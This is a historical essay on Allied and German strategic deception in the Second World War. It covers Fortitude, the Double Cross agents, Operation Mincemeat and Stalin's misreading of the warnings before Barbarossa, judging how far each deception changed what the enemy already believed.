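In a report of 28 October 1943, Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt, the German commander-in-chief in the west, described the Channel coast as his most important front. A translation appears in Historical Section (G.S.), Army Headquarters' *The Campaign in North-West Europe* (1951), a preliminary Canadian Army narrative based mainly on captured documents. Rundstedt reasoned that the sea was narrowest there and the German frontier closest, and that a successful landing would put the German forces in France in a difficult position. He also thought England offered the Allies their best bases for aircraft and airborne troops, and that their supply route would be at its shortest. A landing near Calais would also open the shortest road to the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial district. Rundstedt's defences were strongest there, but he did not think they were strong enough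 to deter the Allies.

Hitler agreed. In Directive 51, issued six days later, he predicted that the decisive battle would take place where Germany was preparing to bombard England with long-range weapons, because the Allies "must and will attack" there. General Hans von Salmuth, whose Fifteenth Army held the coast from the Dutch border to just beyond the Seine, had made the same argument a week earlier. He wrote that the new weapons, once ready to fire, would force the British to invade in his sector.

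The Germans already expected a landing at the Pas-de-Calais when the Allies adopted Fortitude in February 1944, so the plan did not create that expectation. The Allies had staged a show of force in the Channel in September 1943, but Rundstedt suspected that it might have been a feint, and his five reasons for expecting the landing at the Pas-de-Calais were geographical.

The German expectation was also vaguer than the usual story suggests. In December Salmuth forecast landings on a broad front from Dunkirk to Cherbourg, with the main effort around Calais and on both sides of the mouth of the Somme, more than fifty miles further south. Rundstedt had no doubts about the Somme as the probable centre, but warned in the same letter that the real one would become clear only during the fighting, and that the landings might reach as far as Normandy. *Behind Enemy Plans* (Podliska, Hecox and Sagun,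 2021) concludes that the high command had settled in 1943 on the Fifteenth Army's sector as the decisive one. That seems about right, since the Germans favoured a stretch of coast rather than a single beach.

### Hitler's interest in Normandy

In mid-February 1944, reports of troops gathering in south-west England alarmed Hitler, and he wanted reserves moved to Brittany. On 4 March he named Normandy and Brittany as particularly threatened. He kept pressing the point, and on 6 May General Alfred Jodl, his chief of operations, telephoned Rundstedt's headquarters to say that the enemy's first objective would be the Cotentin, the peninsula that ends at Cherbourg. Jodl demanded reinforcements for it, including the 91st Airlanding Division. Rundstedt's staff asked to send the division to Nantes instead, but the high command refused. By 16 May it was north-west of Carentan, a few miles behind what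 became an American landing beach. The 21st Panzer Division had finished moving to the Caen area, near the future British beaches, on 6 May.

Nobody has established why Hitler singled out Normandy. The Historical Section surmised that he had learned something from Cicero, a spy in the British embassy in Ankara. *The Germans in France, 1940-1944*, a chapter of the later Canadian official history, leaves the question open and adds that Hitler seems to have worried more about Cherbourg and Brest than about the beaches the Allies used. He was probably thinking of ports, because German staffs assumed that an invader would need a large one early.

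A few of his commanders were also starting to think the landing might come in Normandy. Admiral Theodor Krancke, who commanded the navy in the west, wrote in April that the attack might well come in the Cotentin. On 29 May Rundstedt observed that Allied bombing of the Seine bridges was cutting Normandy off from the coast to the north, which he said might indicate "enemy designs on Normandy".

The Germans, then, were not simply convinced that the Allies would land at the Pas-de-Calais, but a commander could expect a landing in Normandy and still expect a bigger one elsewhere. On 24 January, two days after the Allies landed at Anzio in Italy, Jodl told Hitler that the Allies would first attack around the edges of Europe to disperse German strength and then make the decisive assault across the Channel. Hitler agreed, but on 4 March he said that the Allies lacked the forces for cross-Channel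 attacks at many points.

### How the Allies knew

The deceivers could follow much of this through Ultra. By spring 1944, codebreakers at Bletchley Park were reading German secret service and army signals, and from March they could also read the enciphered teleprinter link between Rundstedt's headquarters and Berlin. They saw the reinforcements going to Normandy. When Ultra intelligence showed in late May that the 91st Airlanding Division was in the Cotentin, American planners moved the 82nd Airborne Division's drop zones to avoid it.

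Hitler's reasoning seldom appeared in army signals. The Allies' best source on it was Hiroshi Oshima, the Japanese ambassador in Berlin, whom Hitler trusted and talked to freely. Oshima radioed his reports to Tokyo in a diplomatic cipher that American codebreakers had broken in 1940. These intercepts were not strictly Ultra, which came from German signals. Oshima met Hitler on 27 May, and the Allies read his account of the conversation before D-Day.

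Hitler told him that the Allies had about eighty divisions ready in Britain. He expected diversions against Norway, Denmark, south-western France and the French Mediterranean coast. He thought the Allies would then establish a bridgehead in Normandy or Brittany and, after seeing how that went, open the real second front across the Straits of Dover.

This was mixed news for the planners. A landing in Normandy would not surprise Hitler, who had already sent troops to oppose one, but he was ready to treat it as a preliminary attack. He had also come to overestimate Allied strength. In March he had thought the Allies too weak for many separate attacks, but now he predicted a series of them. Eisenhower had only 37 divisions, and the deceivers were partly responsible for the overestimate, though German intelligence officers added to it themselves.

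### The plan

The Allies could not hide the armies assembling in southern England. An early draft of Fortitude tried to make them look unready so that the Germans would expect a later invasion. Colonel David Strangeways, who ran deception for General Montgomery's army group, thought this would not work and had much of the plan rewritten. The Allies would now show the Germans a second, fictitious army group in the south-east rather than hide the real one in the south.

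The story had two stages. Before D-Day, the Germans were to believe that the main attack would come at the Pas-de-Calais, several weeks after the real date. After D-Day, they were to believe that Normandy was a diversion to draw their reserves away from the Pas-de-Calais, where the second army group would land once the reserves had gone. A lie about where an attack will fall ordinarily stops working when the attack begins. The second stage made this one much more durable by turning the real landing into a reason to expect the false one, which would seem closer with every German division that left for Normandy.

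The deceivers called the second army group the First United States Army Group, a name that belonged to a real American headquarters planning for later stages of the campaign. They placed the First Canadian Army and the American Third Army under Patton. Both armies existed, but some of their divisions were far from where the story put them, and all of them were due to follow the first troops into Normandy. Patton was a good choice because Foreign Armies West, the branch of German army intelligence that studied Britain and America, thought highly of him. In March it had noted his employment in England as a sign that the Allies were giving commands to men with experience of landings.

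An American signals battalion transmitted the radio traffic that such a headquarters and its divisions would have produced. The dummy landing craft lay in ports and rivers from Norfolk round to Kent. Few Germans can have seen them. According to *The Germans in France*, there seems to have been no German reconnaissance flight over the Folkestone and Dover area between 26 July 1943 and 24 May 1944. When aircraft did get through on 24 May, Foreign Armies West worked out how many troops the landing craft along the south coast could carry:

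| Harbours, from east to west | Estimated capacity |
|---|---|
| Dover and Folkestone | "small increase" since July 1943 |
| Southampton and Portsmouth | 3 divisions |
| Poole, Weymouth and Portland | 2½ divisions |
| Salcombe, Dartmouth and Brixham | 2 divisions |
| Plymouth | 1 division |
| Falmouth | 1½ divisions |

This was some of the best physical evidence the Germans had, and it contradicted the deception story, because all the craft, enough for ten divisions, lay well to the west of the army group that was supposedly about to sail. The day before, Foreign Armies West had called for particular alertness in the middle and western Channel, but it continued to place the Allied objective anywhere between the Scheldt, on the Dutch coast, and Brittany.

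The bombing was harder to interpret, because the Allies attacked the whole coast from Cherbourg to Ostend. They also broke the bridges over the Seine, which lies between the Pas-de-Calais and Normandy, so the damage affected the defence of both. Field Marshal Erwin Rommel commanded the armies along the Channel under Rundstedt. On 5 June his staff reported, much as Jervis would have predicted, that the attacks on the bridges, and on fortifications between Dunkirk and Dieppe, confirmed the "previously assumed focal point" of the invasion. In his own report that day, Rundstedt also leaned towards that stretch of coast, but he pointed out that breaking the bridges would help an attack on Normandy just as much.

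### Garbo, Brutus and the Double Cross system

The Germans had so few aircraft over England that they depended heavily on spies. Under MI5's Double Cross system, captured or volunteer German agents sent their employers whatever MI5 wanted. By 1942 MI5 was confident that it controlled every German agent of any importance in Britain. The Twenty Committee, named for the double cross in the Roman numeral XX and led by the Oxford historian J. C. Masterman, decided which true facts the agents could give away.

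The Germans would soon have stopped listening to an agent who reported nothing true, so the British needed truths that the Germans could check but not use, and often found them by sending accurate news too late. The best-known agent, Garbo, was Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard who had offered himself to the Germans on his own initiative and at first, from Lisbon, made up his reports about Britain. MI5 brought him to London in 1942, where he and his case officer, Tomás Harris, gradually invented 27 sub-agents. Before the Allied landings in North Africa that November, Garbo wrote a letter with accurate news of the preparations. It was postmarked before the landings, but MI5 made sure that it reached the Germans afterwards. They praised the report and regretted that it had come too late. Unlike the enemy in Sobel's model, Garbo built his reputation without giving away anything useful.

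Brutus was Roman Czerniawski, a Polish air force officer who had run a spy network in occupied France until the Germans caught him in 1941. They sent him to Britain to spy for them, and he told the British everything. As a serving officer he could plausibly work at a headquarters, so the deceivers pretended to post him to Patton's headquarters and had him report how the army group was organised. Garbo's sub-agents were supposed to be people living or working near the troops, and they reported what they might notice there, such as a divisional badge, a new camp, or a convoy and its direction.

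Sending the story in pieces made it more believable, because a waiter could plausibly have seen a badge but would not have known the whole Allied plan. Reports from several places also looked independent. Masterman's colleagues hoped, too, that German analysts would trust a conclusion they had worked out themselves more than one a spy had given them.

Some pieces of the deception story appear in the German reports that the Historical Section translated. On 13 May, Foreign Armies West cited a "reasonably reliable source" for the presence of the American VIII Corps in south-east England, probably near Folkestone. The deception story put the corps there, but its real headquarters was in the north-west. On 29 May "a reliable agent's report" placed the American 83rd Infantry Division between Dover and Deal, again as the story required. The Germans took longer to accept other pieces. On 22 May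 an agent reported the headquarters of the 2nd Canadian Division near Dover, but the German map for D-Day still showed the division at Bognor, far to the west. By 13 June Foreign Armies West believed that it was at Dover.

The Allies allowed Garbo to warn the Germans of the invasion, because a man with 27 informants would have looked useless, or worse, if he had missed it. Eisenhower's headquarters agreed that he could send the warning at about three in the morning on 6 June, a few hours before the first troops came ashore, and he asked his contacts in Madrid to listen for him that night. Madrid did not answer for hours. Garbo complained bitterly, and could now claim that he had been right and that German negligence had wasted his work. The Germans would have learned little from the warning even if Madrid had been listening. The second part of *The Campaign in North-West Europe*, by the Historical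 Section (G.S.), Army Headquarters, quotes war diaries that record parachutists in Normandy from about one o'clock, and both German armies on the Channel had ordered their highest state of alert by a quarter to two. MI5 kept copies of Garbo's messages to the Germans, and The National Archives' *Juan Pujol-Garcia, codename Garbo, message*, dated 5 June 1944, comes from one of its files.

Garbo used this credit three days later, in a message begun soon after midnight on 9 June that took about two hours to transmit. He listed formations still in south-east England that had taken no part in the fighting. He argued that Normandy was a diversion meant to draw off the German reserves before a decisive attack elsewhere, probably at the Pas-de-Calais, which the Allies had been bombing heavily and which was close to their airfields. After months of leaving this conclusion to the German analysts, he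 stated it outright and asked his contacts to put it before the high command. A shortened version of the message reached Hitler's headquarters that evening. Historians still argue over whether it led to the halt of the 1st SS Panzer Division on its way to Normandy.

MI5 used Ultra to check how its agents were doing. Madrid radioed Garbo's reports on to Berlin, and because the codebreakers could read that link, MI5 could see which reports were forwarded and how much of their wording survived. It could also read the replies. In June Berlin told Madrid that events had confirmed nearly all of the network's recent reports, and asked it to concentrate on the forces in south-eastern and eastern England, which was in effect a request for more of the same. In July the Germans informed Garbo that he had won the Iron Cross. All this was strong evidence that they trusted him, but weaker evidence that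 he had changed their minds, because a staff that already expected a landing in the Pas-de-Calais would also be pleased with a spy who predicted one.

### What German officers wrote after D-Day

Within a day of the Normandy landings, German headquarters were reporting that a second landing was likely. In its assessment for 6 June, Foreign Armies West reported that the "American First Army Group", with about 25 large formations north and south of the Thames, had not yet gone into action. It concluded that the Allies were planning another large operation, perhaps near the narrowest part of the Channel. Rundstedt's report on the day's fighting described the Normandy attack as in all probability "merely a forerunner". Rommel's staff also expected another large landing on the Channel coast and mentioned smoke screens at Dover, presumably one of the few Allied displays visible from France. The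 staff admitted that they could not form a firm picture without air reconnaissance.

Garbo's long message therefore repeated what Foreign Armies West had already concluded, partly from the agents' reports. In March the same office had expected an assault by two British and two American armies. By 6 June it was describing an entire American army group, with the name and location the deceivers had given it. Rundstedt's five reasons could not have led the office to believe in those 25 formations. The Germans might still have suspected a diversion without them, since Jodl had predicted one in January, before the Allies adopted Fortitude. But once they believed in the army group, they had a specific reason to wait for it to land.

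The belief also became hard to test. On 8 June, Foreign Armies West noted that none of the troops from south-eastern and eastern England had appeared in Normandy, and concluded that the Allies were saving them for another operation. But they would also have been absent if they didn't exist. The office had better evidence in its own count of shipping. At the end of May it had estimated that all the Allied craft and ships it had found could carry about 16½ divisions. Rommel's staff now estimated that about ten divisions had landed in Normandy, along with three or four parachute divisions. An analyst who compared the two figures might have wondered how 25 more formations would cross, although the ships could make more than one trip.

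German beliefs about where the second landing would come changed from day to day. On the morning of 9 June the Fifteenth Army went on alert, and soon after midday it heard that the high command had definite information of an assault on the Belgian coast the next morning. This alarm began before Garbo's message reached Hitler's headquarters. Krancke wrote in his war diary that, having weighed the whole situation, he was "unable to share this belief", and no landing came in Belgium. On 12 June Rommel refused to send a division from the Dieppe area to help in Normandy, saying that he was more worried about the Somme. The Historical Section calls the Fifteenth Army's conviction a triumph of Allied deception. The army's war diary does show the conviction very clearly, but Rommel's worry about the Somme closely resembles what Salmuth and Rundstedt had written to each other the previous Christmas.

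Eisenhower later reported that the Allies had kept up their troop concentrations in the south-east, and their displays of real and dummy shipping, for as long as they could after D-Day. But the real formations in Patton's army group had to go to France, where German troops would sooner or later identify them. The deceivers told the Germans that Eisenhower had been forced to borrow these formations because the fighting in Normandy was going badly, and replaced them with fictitious ones. Rommel's headquarters was still expecting a second landing further north on 10 July. The Germans began to think it less likely only on 21 July. On 27 July, seven weeks after D-Day, they stopped expecting it, and the Fifteenth Army's infantry divisions began moving to Normandy.

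## Operation Mincemeat and Hitler's fear of a landing in the Balkans

In the spring of 1943, a year before Fortitude, the Allies were preparing to invade Sicily and wanted the Germans to expect a landing elsewhere. They threatened Greece and Sardinia, and in Operation Mincemeat British intelligence supported the threat by planting forged letters on a dead man for the Germans to find. Hitler was worried about Greece well before anyone in Berlin read the letters, although in the popular version they fooled him into defending it.

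### What the Germans and Italians already expected

In Directive 47, of 28 December 1942, Hitler warned that the Allies might attack Crete, the Aegean bases and the Balkan peninsula, with help from local uprisings. He made the Dodecanese islands, Crete and the Peloponnese (the southern part of mainland Greece) the main points of coastal defence. The forged letters, which described a landing in the Peloponnese, reached the Germans more than four months later.

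In *Hitler's Decision on the Defense of Italy*, Mavrogordato gives the German high command's reasons for fearing a Balkan landing. Germany depended on the region's bauxite and copper, and Romania's oilfields were close by. A landing might shake Germany's allies Hungary and Romania and draw Turkey into the war. Greece would be hard to reinforce because everything had to travel down a single 1,300-kilometre railway, which aircraft and partisans could cut. An army that landed in Italy would eventually have to cross the Alps, whereas one in the Balkans could enter central Europe through the Ljubljana Gap, an old invasion route. The high command was making these arguments in July, after seeing the letters, but none of them depends on the letters' contents.

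The memory of 1918 also contributed to Hitler's fear of a Balkan landing. That September an Allied army broke out from Salonika, in northern Greece, and Bulgaria left the war two weeks later. Germany asked for an armistice within days.

The German navy was less worried. According to the Office of Naval Intelligence's *War Diary of the German Naval Staff* (1948), a translation of the captured original, on 1 May 1943 the staff wanted Italian submarines based in the Aegean to operate off Libya, because the main effort was in the central Mediterranean. Admiral Karl Dönitz, the navy's commander-in-chief, did not think it worthwhile to use them in the Aegean.

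Sardinia was also already a concern. On the same day, the Italian admiralty was insisting on keeping submarines off the island because it expected a landing there. Its staff explained why to Dönitz on 12 May, according to minutes printed in Brassey's Naval Annual (1948). They thought the Allies would need the Tunisian ports of Bizerta and Tunis to invade Sicily, and that clearing the minefields in between would take one to four weeks. The Italians therefore expected a landing in Sardinia first, and perhaps one in Sicily after 22 June.

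### Plan Barclay

Mincemeat was part of Plan Barclay, the Allied deception for the whole Mediterranean. To make a Greek landing believable, its planners had to persuade the Germans that the Allies had a spare army in the Middle East, since the real one was fighting in Tunisia.

Dudley Clarke, who ran deception from Cairo, had been inventing divisions since 1942, at first to discourage an attack on the weak British forces in the region. By 1943 he had a fictional Twelfth Army of twelve divisions. His staff supported it with false radio traffic and troop movements, recruited Greek interpreters and collected maps of Greece. From 21 June until just after the invasion of Sicily, British agents and Greek resistance fighters also sabotaged communications in Greece, as they might have before a real landing.

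Some of this seems to have reached the German naval staff. On 12 May the staff recorded in its war diary an agent's report that fresh Canadian, Australian and New Zealand troops had moved from Suez to Syria. Two days later "a reliable agent" reported that the Allies were choosing Greek sailors for future landings based on their knowledge of the islands. The German command in the south-east had also noticed a sharp increase in Allied air activity over southern Greece.

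As in Fortitude, the shipping gave the deception less support. On 11 May German reconnaissance photographs showed that the landing transports had left Alexandria. The next day aircraft found many landing craft at Arzeu, in Algeria, and a landing exercise under way. The craft could have been meant for Sardinia or Sicily, but they were a long way from Greece.

### The body and the letters

The British knew papers could reach the enemy through Spain. In September 1942 an RAF flying boat crashed off Cádiz with a courier carrying details of the coming landings in North Africa, including the date. As The Past's *The corpse that fooled Hitler* recounts, the Spanish returned the bodies, but the British could not tell whether the Germans had seen the courier's letters.

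Charles Cholmondeley and Ewen Montagu, the intelligence officers behind Mincemeat, set out to repeat the accident with false papers. According to the National WWII Museum's *Secret Agents, Secret Armies*, the planners repeatedly doubted it would work. They obtained the body of Glyndwr Michael, a homeless Welshman who had died after eating rat poison, and gave him the identity of Major William Martin of the Royal Marines. Zabecki (2023), in *Operation Mincemeat*, explains that they chose the name because the Navy List had so many William Martins that anyone who read of the death might think of one of the others. Secretaries in Montagu's office supplied love letters and a photograph of a fiancée. On 30 April 1943 the submarine *Seraph* put the body into the sea off Huelva, in south-western Spain.

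Martin carried three letters from senior officers. The most important, from General Archibald Nye in London to General Harold Alexander in North Africa, named two landing areas in the Peloponnese, around Kalamata and south of Cape Araxos, and the divisions that would attack them. It also mentioned an operation at an unnamed place in the western Mediterranean, for which the Allies would use Sicily as the cover target. In the second letter, Lord Mountbatten, the head of Combined Operations, recommended Martin as an expert on landings, asked for him back after the assault, and made a joke about sardines. The third, from Mountbatten to Eisenhower, was padding.

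The letters stated that Greece was a target and left the reader to infer that Sardinia was another. They also presented Sicily as a bluff, which was clever because the Allies could not hide all their preparations to invade it, and a German who believed the letters could dismiss any he saw as part of the cover plan. Nye's letter used "Husky", the real code name for the invasion of Sicily, for the landing in Greece, so that any later leak of the name would point to the wrong country.

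Getting the letters read was harder than the planners had hoped. The Spanish navy took charge of the briefcase and sent it to Cádiz. According to SuperSummary's study guide to Ben Macintyre's *Operation Mincemeat*, an officer working for the Germans photographed some of the contents there, but the Spanish refused him the sealed letters. An admiral then sent everything to Madrid unopened. About nine days after the body came ashore, a lieutenant-colonel on the Spanish general staff let German intelligence have the letters. The Germans kept the originals for an hour. The Spanish then put them back in their envelopes and returned them to the British.

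### How the Germans read them

Alexis von Roenne, the head of Foreign Armies West, assessed the letters on 11 May and called the circumstances and contents "absolutely convincing proof" that they were reliable. Far Outliers' *Nazi Intelligence Failure in 1943?* (2026), which reprints this part of Macintyre's book, points out that he had only a second-hand account of the discovery and that no German had examined the body. His office usually distrusted uncorroborated reports from the Abwehr, the military intelligence service that had obtained the letters. Macintyre suggests that von Roenne, who hated Hitler, may have known the letters were false.

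Von Roenne inferred Sardinia from the mention of sardines, and he expected only a small, commando-type attack there because Mountbatten wanted Martin back soon. Yet by 13 May the naval war diary was reporting the army general staff's view that the letters might concern only subsidiary operations, and that the main landing would presumably be on Sardinia. German readers could take the hint about Sardinia to mean either a raid or the main invasion, but the places and divisions given for Greece left them no such choice. The naval staff also recorded "Husky" as the landing in the Peloponnese, as the British intended.

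Another report seemed to support the letters. On 11 May the German embassy in Madrid passed on a warning from "reliable Spanish sources" of an early offensive against Sardinia and Corsica. Spanish officers had been handling Martin's papers for days, so the warning may have been based on the letters themselves, although they did not mention Corsica.

Hitler may not have needed the letters to choose Sardinia. When Dönitz saw him on the afternoon of 11 May, Hitler already intended to hold the island with all available forces and thought an occupation of Sicily less likely. Von Roenne's assessment bears the same date, so Hitler could have heard about the letters by then. But according to the editorial note in Brassey's Naval Annual, the letters were discovered and Hitler saw them during Dönitz's visit to Italy, which began the next day. If the note is right, Hitler favored defending Sardinia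 before he saw any evidence from Martin's briefcase.

In Rome on 13 May, Mussolini told Dönitz that Sicily was in the greatest danger, because the British press kept saying how much shipping a free passage through the Mediterranean would save. Field Marshal Albert Kesselring, the senior German commander in Italy, agreed that Sicily was the likelier target. When Dönitz reported to Hitler the following day, Hitler disagreed with Mussolini and said that the captured order "confirms the assumption" that the main attacks would fall on Sardinia and the Peloponnese.

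A confirming deception should show its effect at close to this kind of moment. Hitler had just heard a correct warning, but he had a false document that contradicted it, and he kept his belief, which he said the document "confirms". He might have ignored the warning even without the document, since Mussolini's argument from the newspapers was not very strong and Hitler told Dönitz at the same meeting that he did not trust the Italian upper class.

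The British learned of their success almost at once. A decrypted German message predicted large landings in both the eastern and western Mediterranean and repeated the details of the supposed attack on Greece. London cabled Churchill, who was in Washington, that Mincemeat had reached "the right people" and that they seemed likely to act on it. Ultra decrypts had confirmed that the Germans believed the Greek story, but not that they would leave Sicily weak.

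### What the Germans moved

The letters could have caused only decisions made after about 9 May, and several of the moves that people associate with them had begun earlier or had another purpose as well:

| Move | Date in 1943 | What was already under way |
|---|---|---|
| German divisions in the Balkans rise from five to more than thirteen | January to July | Hitler had ordered stronger coastal defences in December 1942 |
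| 1st Mountain Division goes from Russia to Yugoslavia, then Greece | April to July | It was in Yugoslavia, for operations against partisans, before the letters arrived |
| 1st Panzer Division goes from France to the Peloponnese | British decrypt the order on 21 May; division arrives in June | It was refitting in France; the order followed the letters |
| A reinforced regiment goes to Corsica | Ordered by 12 May | Hitler was already planning to hold neighbouring Sardinia on 11 May |
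| Supplies stored in Italy for Africa go to Greece | Planned by 13 May | Defeat in Tunisia had made them available |
| One division forms on Sardinia and two on Sicily | May to July | Troops meant for Africa were waiting in Italy |

The letters' most likely effect on German troop movements was the transfer of the 1st Panzer Division, an armoured unit, to the area the letters named. The British read the order ten days after von Roenne's assessment. But the timing doesn't show when the German staff first thought of sending the division, and historians disagree about how much the letters contributed.

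The high command had a second reason to send troops to Greece. Most of the garrison was Italian, and in May the high command began drafting plans to take over the defence of Italy and the Balkans if Italy collapsed or changed sides. Partisans were a third reason for reinforcing the region. *Partisans in the Balkans*, a forum post by Raúl M, gives the example of the 297th Infantry Division, which the Germans re-formed at Bordeaux and in June put under their commander in Serbia for security duties. The rise from five divisions to more than thirteen therefore does not measure Mincemeat's success.

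### How the three claims fared

The letters' claim about Sicily required the largest change in German thinking, and it had the least visible effect on what the Germans did. Von Roenne accepted it so completely that he suggested Germany only pretend to reinforce Sicily, but Germany did reinforce it. At the meeting where Hitler named Sardinia and the Peloponnese, his transport officer proposed shipping 200,000 tons of supplies a month to Sicily and 80,000 to Sardinia. Sicily's larger garrison explains some of that difference, but the plans suggest that not everybody considered the island safe. Mussolini had asked Germany for six armoured battalions, intending three for Sicily, two for Sardinia and one for southern Italy.

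By July, two German divisions were on Sicily. A British official despatch in The Gazette describes a battle group at Caltagirone, placed to strike at Gela, one of the beaches where the Americans landed on 10 July. The letters' claim that Sicily was a bluff did not stop Hitler's commanders from preparing to defend it, though he might well have sent more troops there if he had never seen the letters.

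Hitler and the Italian admiralty already thought a landing in Sardinia likely, but this belief had a limited effect on where troops were sent. The letters mentioned Sardinia only indirectly, and Mussolini and Kesselring had good reasons to think Sicily the more likely target. In the end, Sardinia got one German division and Sicily got two.

The Greek claim met the least resistance. According to Mavrogordato, all the responsible German generals and Hitler's military advisers thought the Allies' strategic goal was the Balkans, including Kesselring and Rommel, who disagreed about most things in Italy. Unlike the other two claims, it could survive a landing in Sicily, because the Allies might still attack Greece next. On 17 July, a week after they landed in Sicily, Hitler told Dönitz that the next landing would apparently come in the Balkans, and that reinforcing them was as important as holding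 Italy.

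## The Eastern Front: Stalin deceived in 1941, the German army deceived in 1944

Hitler set out his fears for the Balkans in a directive months before the British forged a letter about the region. Stalin left no comparable record of his beliefs. Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, Operation Barbarossa, surprised him despite dozens of warnings, and historians still disagree about what he had believed. Exactly three years later, the Red Army opened Operation Bagration, an offensive in Belorussia (now Belarus), against a German army that had put most of its tanks further south. The German forecasts from that spring survive, so it is easier to see what the deception added to what the Germans already expected.

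### What Stalin expected in 1941

Stalin knew that Germany was dangerous, but he did not expect it to attack while it was still fighting Britain. Germany had lost the First World War on two fronts, and he assumed Hitler would not choose to repeat that. Haslam (2000), in *Stalin and the German invasion of Russia 1941*, a review of Gabriel Gorodetsky's archival study *Grand Delusion*, describes how Stalin deduced this instead of relying on what his agents found. The deduction was reasonable, but Hitler saw Britain's resistance as a reason to attack Russia. He told his generals in July 1940 that Britain was holding out in the hope of Russian help, which made defeating Russia a way to end the war in the west. Gorodetsky thinks Stalin assumed Hitler was as pragmatic as he was, according to *Hitler's ideal war weapon* in Times Higher Education.

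Stalin also expected Hitler to make demands before any attack. If Hitler wanted grain or oil, he could threaten first and fight only if Stalin refused, which would leave time to bargain or mobilise. This belief rested on about five cases. In 1938 and 1939 Hitler made demands before he took Austria, the Sudetenland, the rest of the Czech lands and the Lithuanian port of Memel, and he spent months demanding Danzig before he invaded Poland. His later attacks did not follow this pattern. Denmark and Norway received his demands in April 1940 while his troops were landing. He invaded the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg the next month without an ultimatum, and did the same to Yugoslavia in April 1941, eleven weeks before Barbarossa.

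The U.S. Army's *FM 90-2* calls this weakness, drawing a critical inference from a very small sample, the "law of small numbers." In Stalin's defence, he had more to offer than the countries Hitler had attacked without warning. Soviet trains were carrying grain and oil to Germany under a trade agreement, so Hitler might have gained more by threatening Stalin, without a war.

Finally, Stalin suspected Britain of trying to drag him into the war. Pirnie (1985), in *Soviet Deception Operations during World War II*, writes that Stalin took reports of German preparations for tricks by the Western powers. The suspicion was exaggerated but had some basis. In May 1941 Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, flew to Scotland on a peace mission of his own. Anderson (2000), in another review of *Grand Delusion*, notes that the British then tried to play up Soviet fears that Britain and Germany would make peace.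 This gave Stalin another reason to distrust British warnings.

### The German cover stories

The Germans could not hide an invasion army of some three million men, so they offered other reasons for its presence. One was that the troops were meant for Britain. In February 1941 the German high command began Operations Shark and Harpoon, sham preparations for invading Britain from France and Norway. Steury (2006), reviewing *What Stalin Knew* by the former CIA officer David Murphy, describes two letters from Hitler to Stalin that support the same story. In them Hitler said he had moved troops east to protect them from British bombers and to conceal the preparations for invading Britain. He promised "on my honor as a head of state" not to attack the Soviet Union. Murphy found the letters in published Russian sources, and their authenticity is uncertain. HistoryNet's reviewer thought Murphy's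 short discussion of them raised more questions than it answered.

Shark was unconvincing. The plan called for eight infantry divisions to land at four places between Folkestone and Worthing, but the Germans had only five landing barges and ten fishing smacks to carry them. FM 90-2 lists the operation among its failed deceptions. The story about Britain also became harder to believe as the build-up in the east grew, because the need to protect troops from bombers could explain only so large a force there.

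The other cover story was that Hitler had massed the army to extort concessions, and more troops did nothing to weaken it. Weapons and Warfare describes how German disinformation produced Soviet intelligence reports predicting both war and blackmail, and notes that if the blackmail was real, the war might never come. Suppose Stalin thought that demands were four times as likely as an attack without demands. Hitler would need troops on the border in either case, so a report of another ten divisions there would be about equally likely under both. After eighty such reports, Stalin's odds would still be close to four to one. To change his mind, he would have needed a different sort of evidence, such as the invasion plan itself or a source close to Hitler whom he trusted.

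The blackmail story also gave Stalin a reason to wait, since he could think he had time until the demands arrived. His security chief, Lavrenty Beria, gave him another. On 2 June Beria sent him a very detailed account of the German deployments, but concluded that if Germany did want war with the Soviet Union, it would probably reach an agreement with Britain first. Stalin could therefore expect an ultimatum or an Anglo-German peace before any attack, and neither had come by 22 June.

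### The warnings

Whaley, who compiled the collection of battles, also wrote *Codeword Barbarossa* (1973), which lists 84 warnings that he believed had reached Soviet intelligence. Steury cites a count of 87. These totals make Stalin's error look simpler than it was. Steury doubts that every report Murphy counts as a warning was one. German troop movements in July 1940 may have had nothing to do with an invasion, and the same is true of Hitler's trip to the Baltic coast in May 1941 to visit the battleships *Bismarck* and *Tirpitz*. Steury finds the warning from Germany's own ambassador in Moscow, Friedrich-Werner von der Schulenburg, bizarre. Churchill and Roosevelt also sent warnings, but each had an interest in setting Stalin against Hitler.

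Gorodetsky found that even the best-informed sources often combined accurate facts about German troops with reassuring predictions about what those troops would do, as Beria did. Some officials had reason to write this way, including Filipp Golikov, the head of military intelligence. He suppressed or altered reports that contradicted Stalin. Schulenburg added to the confusion. He opposed the war and was trying to prevent it, but Anderson says his efforts fit neatly with the disinformation from Berlin.

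Steury thinks that once Stalin believed in a conspiracy to mislead him about Germany, any ambiguity or sign of an ulterior motive seemed to him to confirm it. Stalin was right that much of what he read was disinformation, but he had no good way to tell which parts. According to Weapons and Warfare, he dismissed as disinformation whatever he preferred not to believe.

### Whether Stalin needed deceiving

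Many writers had explained surprise attacks by saying that true warnings get lost among irrelevant reports, as Roberta Wohlstetter had argued about Pearl Harbor. Whaley argued that in Barbarossa the Germans had instead replaced Stalin's uncertainty with confidence in something false, which would make this misleading rather than ambiguity-increasing deception.

The German plan only partly fits Whaley's description. Ziemke, in *Stalin Deceived*, calls it a "smorgasbord of disinformation" that offered the Soviets several reassuring but wrong conclusions, including that Hitler had not yet made up his mind. The plan gave Stalin more possible explanations of Hitler's purpose, but he could conclude from any of them that he would have some notice before a war. He was confident and wrong about that, so Whaley's description holds for the belief that mattered most.

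Whaley worked without the Soviet documents that Murphy and Gorodetsky later used. He could show what the Germans had sent out and how Stalin had behaved, but had much less evidence of what Stalin had read. The newer documents have not settled the matter. Murphy blames Stalin's insistence on accepting German deception and rejecting good intelligence, and looks for the cause in Stalin's personality and the system he had built. Pirnie calls it self-deception. Gorodetsky finds the intelligence ambiguous and Stalin's assumptions rational, although he also holds Stalin responsible for the army's unreadiness.

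Haslam objects that a rational man would not have killed or removed so many of his own officers and intelligence staff while Hitler was making his bid for Europe. He writes that Moscow had no contact with its agents in London throughout 1940. If Haslam is right, Stalin might have rejected the truth even without German lies. The lies probably mattered more if Stalin was weighing the evidence, as Gorodetsky argues, because he would then have noticed if nobody had offered him an innocent explanation. Gorodetsky's view of Stalin seems to fit the evidence better on the narrow matter of troops and ultimatums, since other governments made a similar mistake. The British, for example, had at first dismissed rumours of a German-Soviet clash as "wishful thinking".

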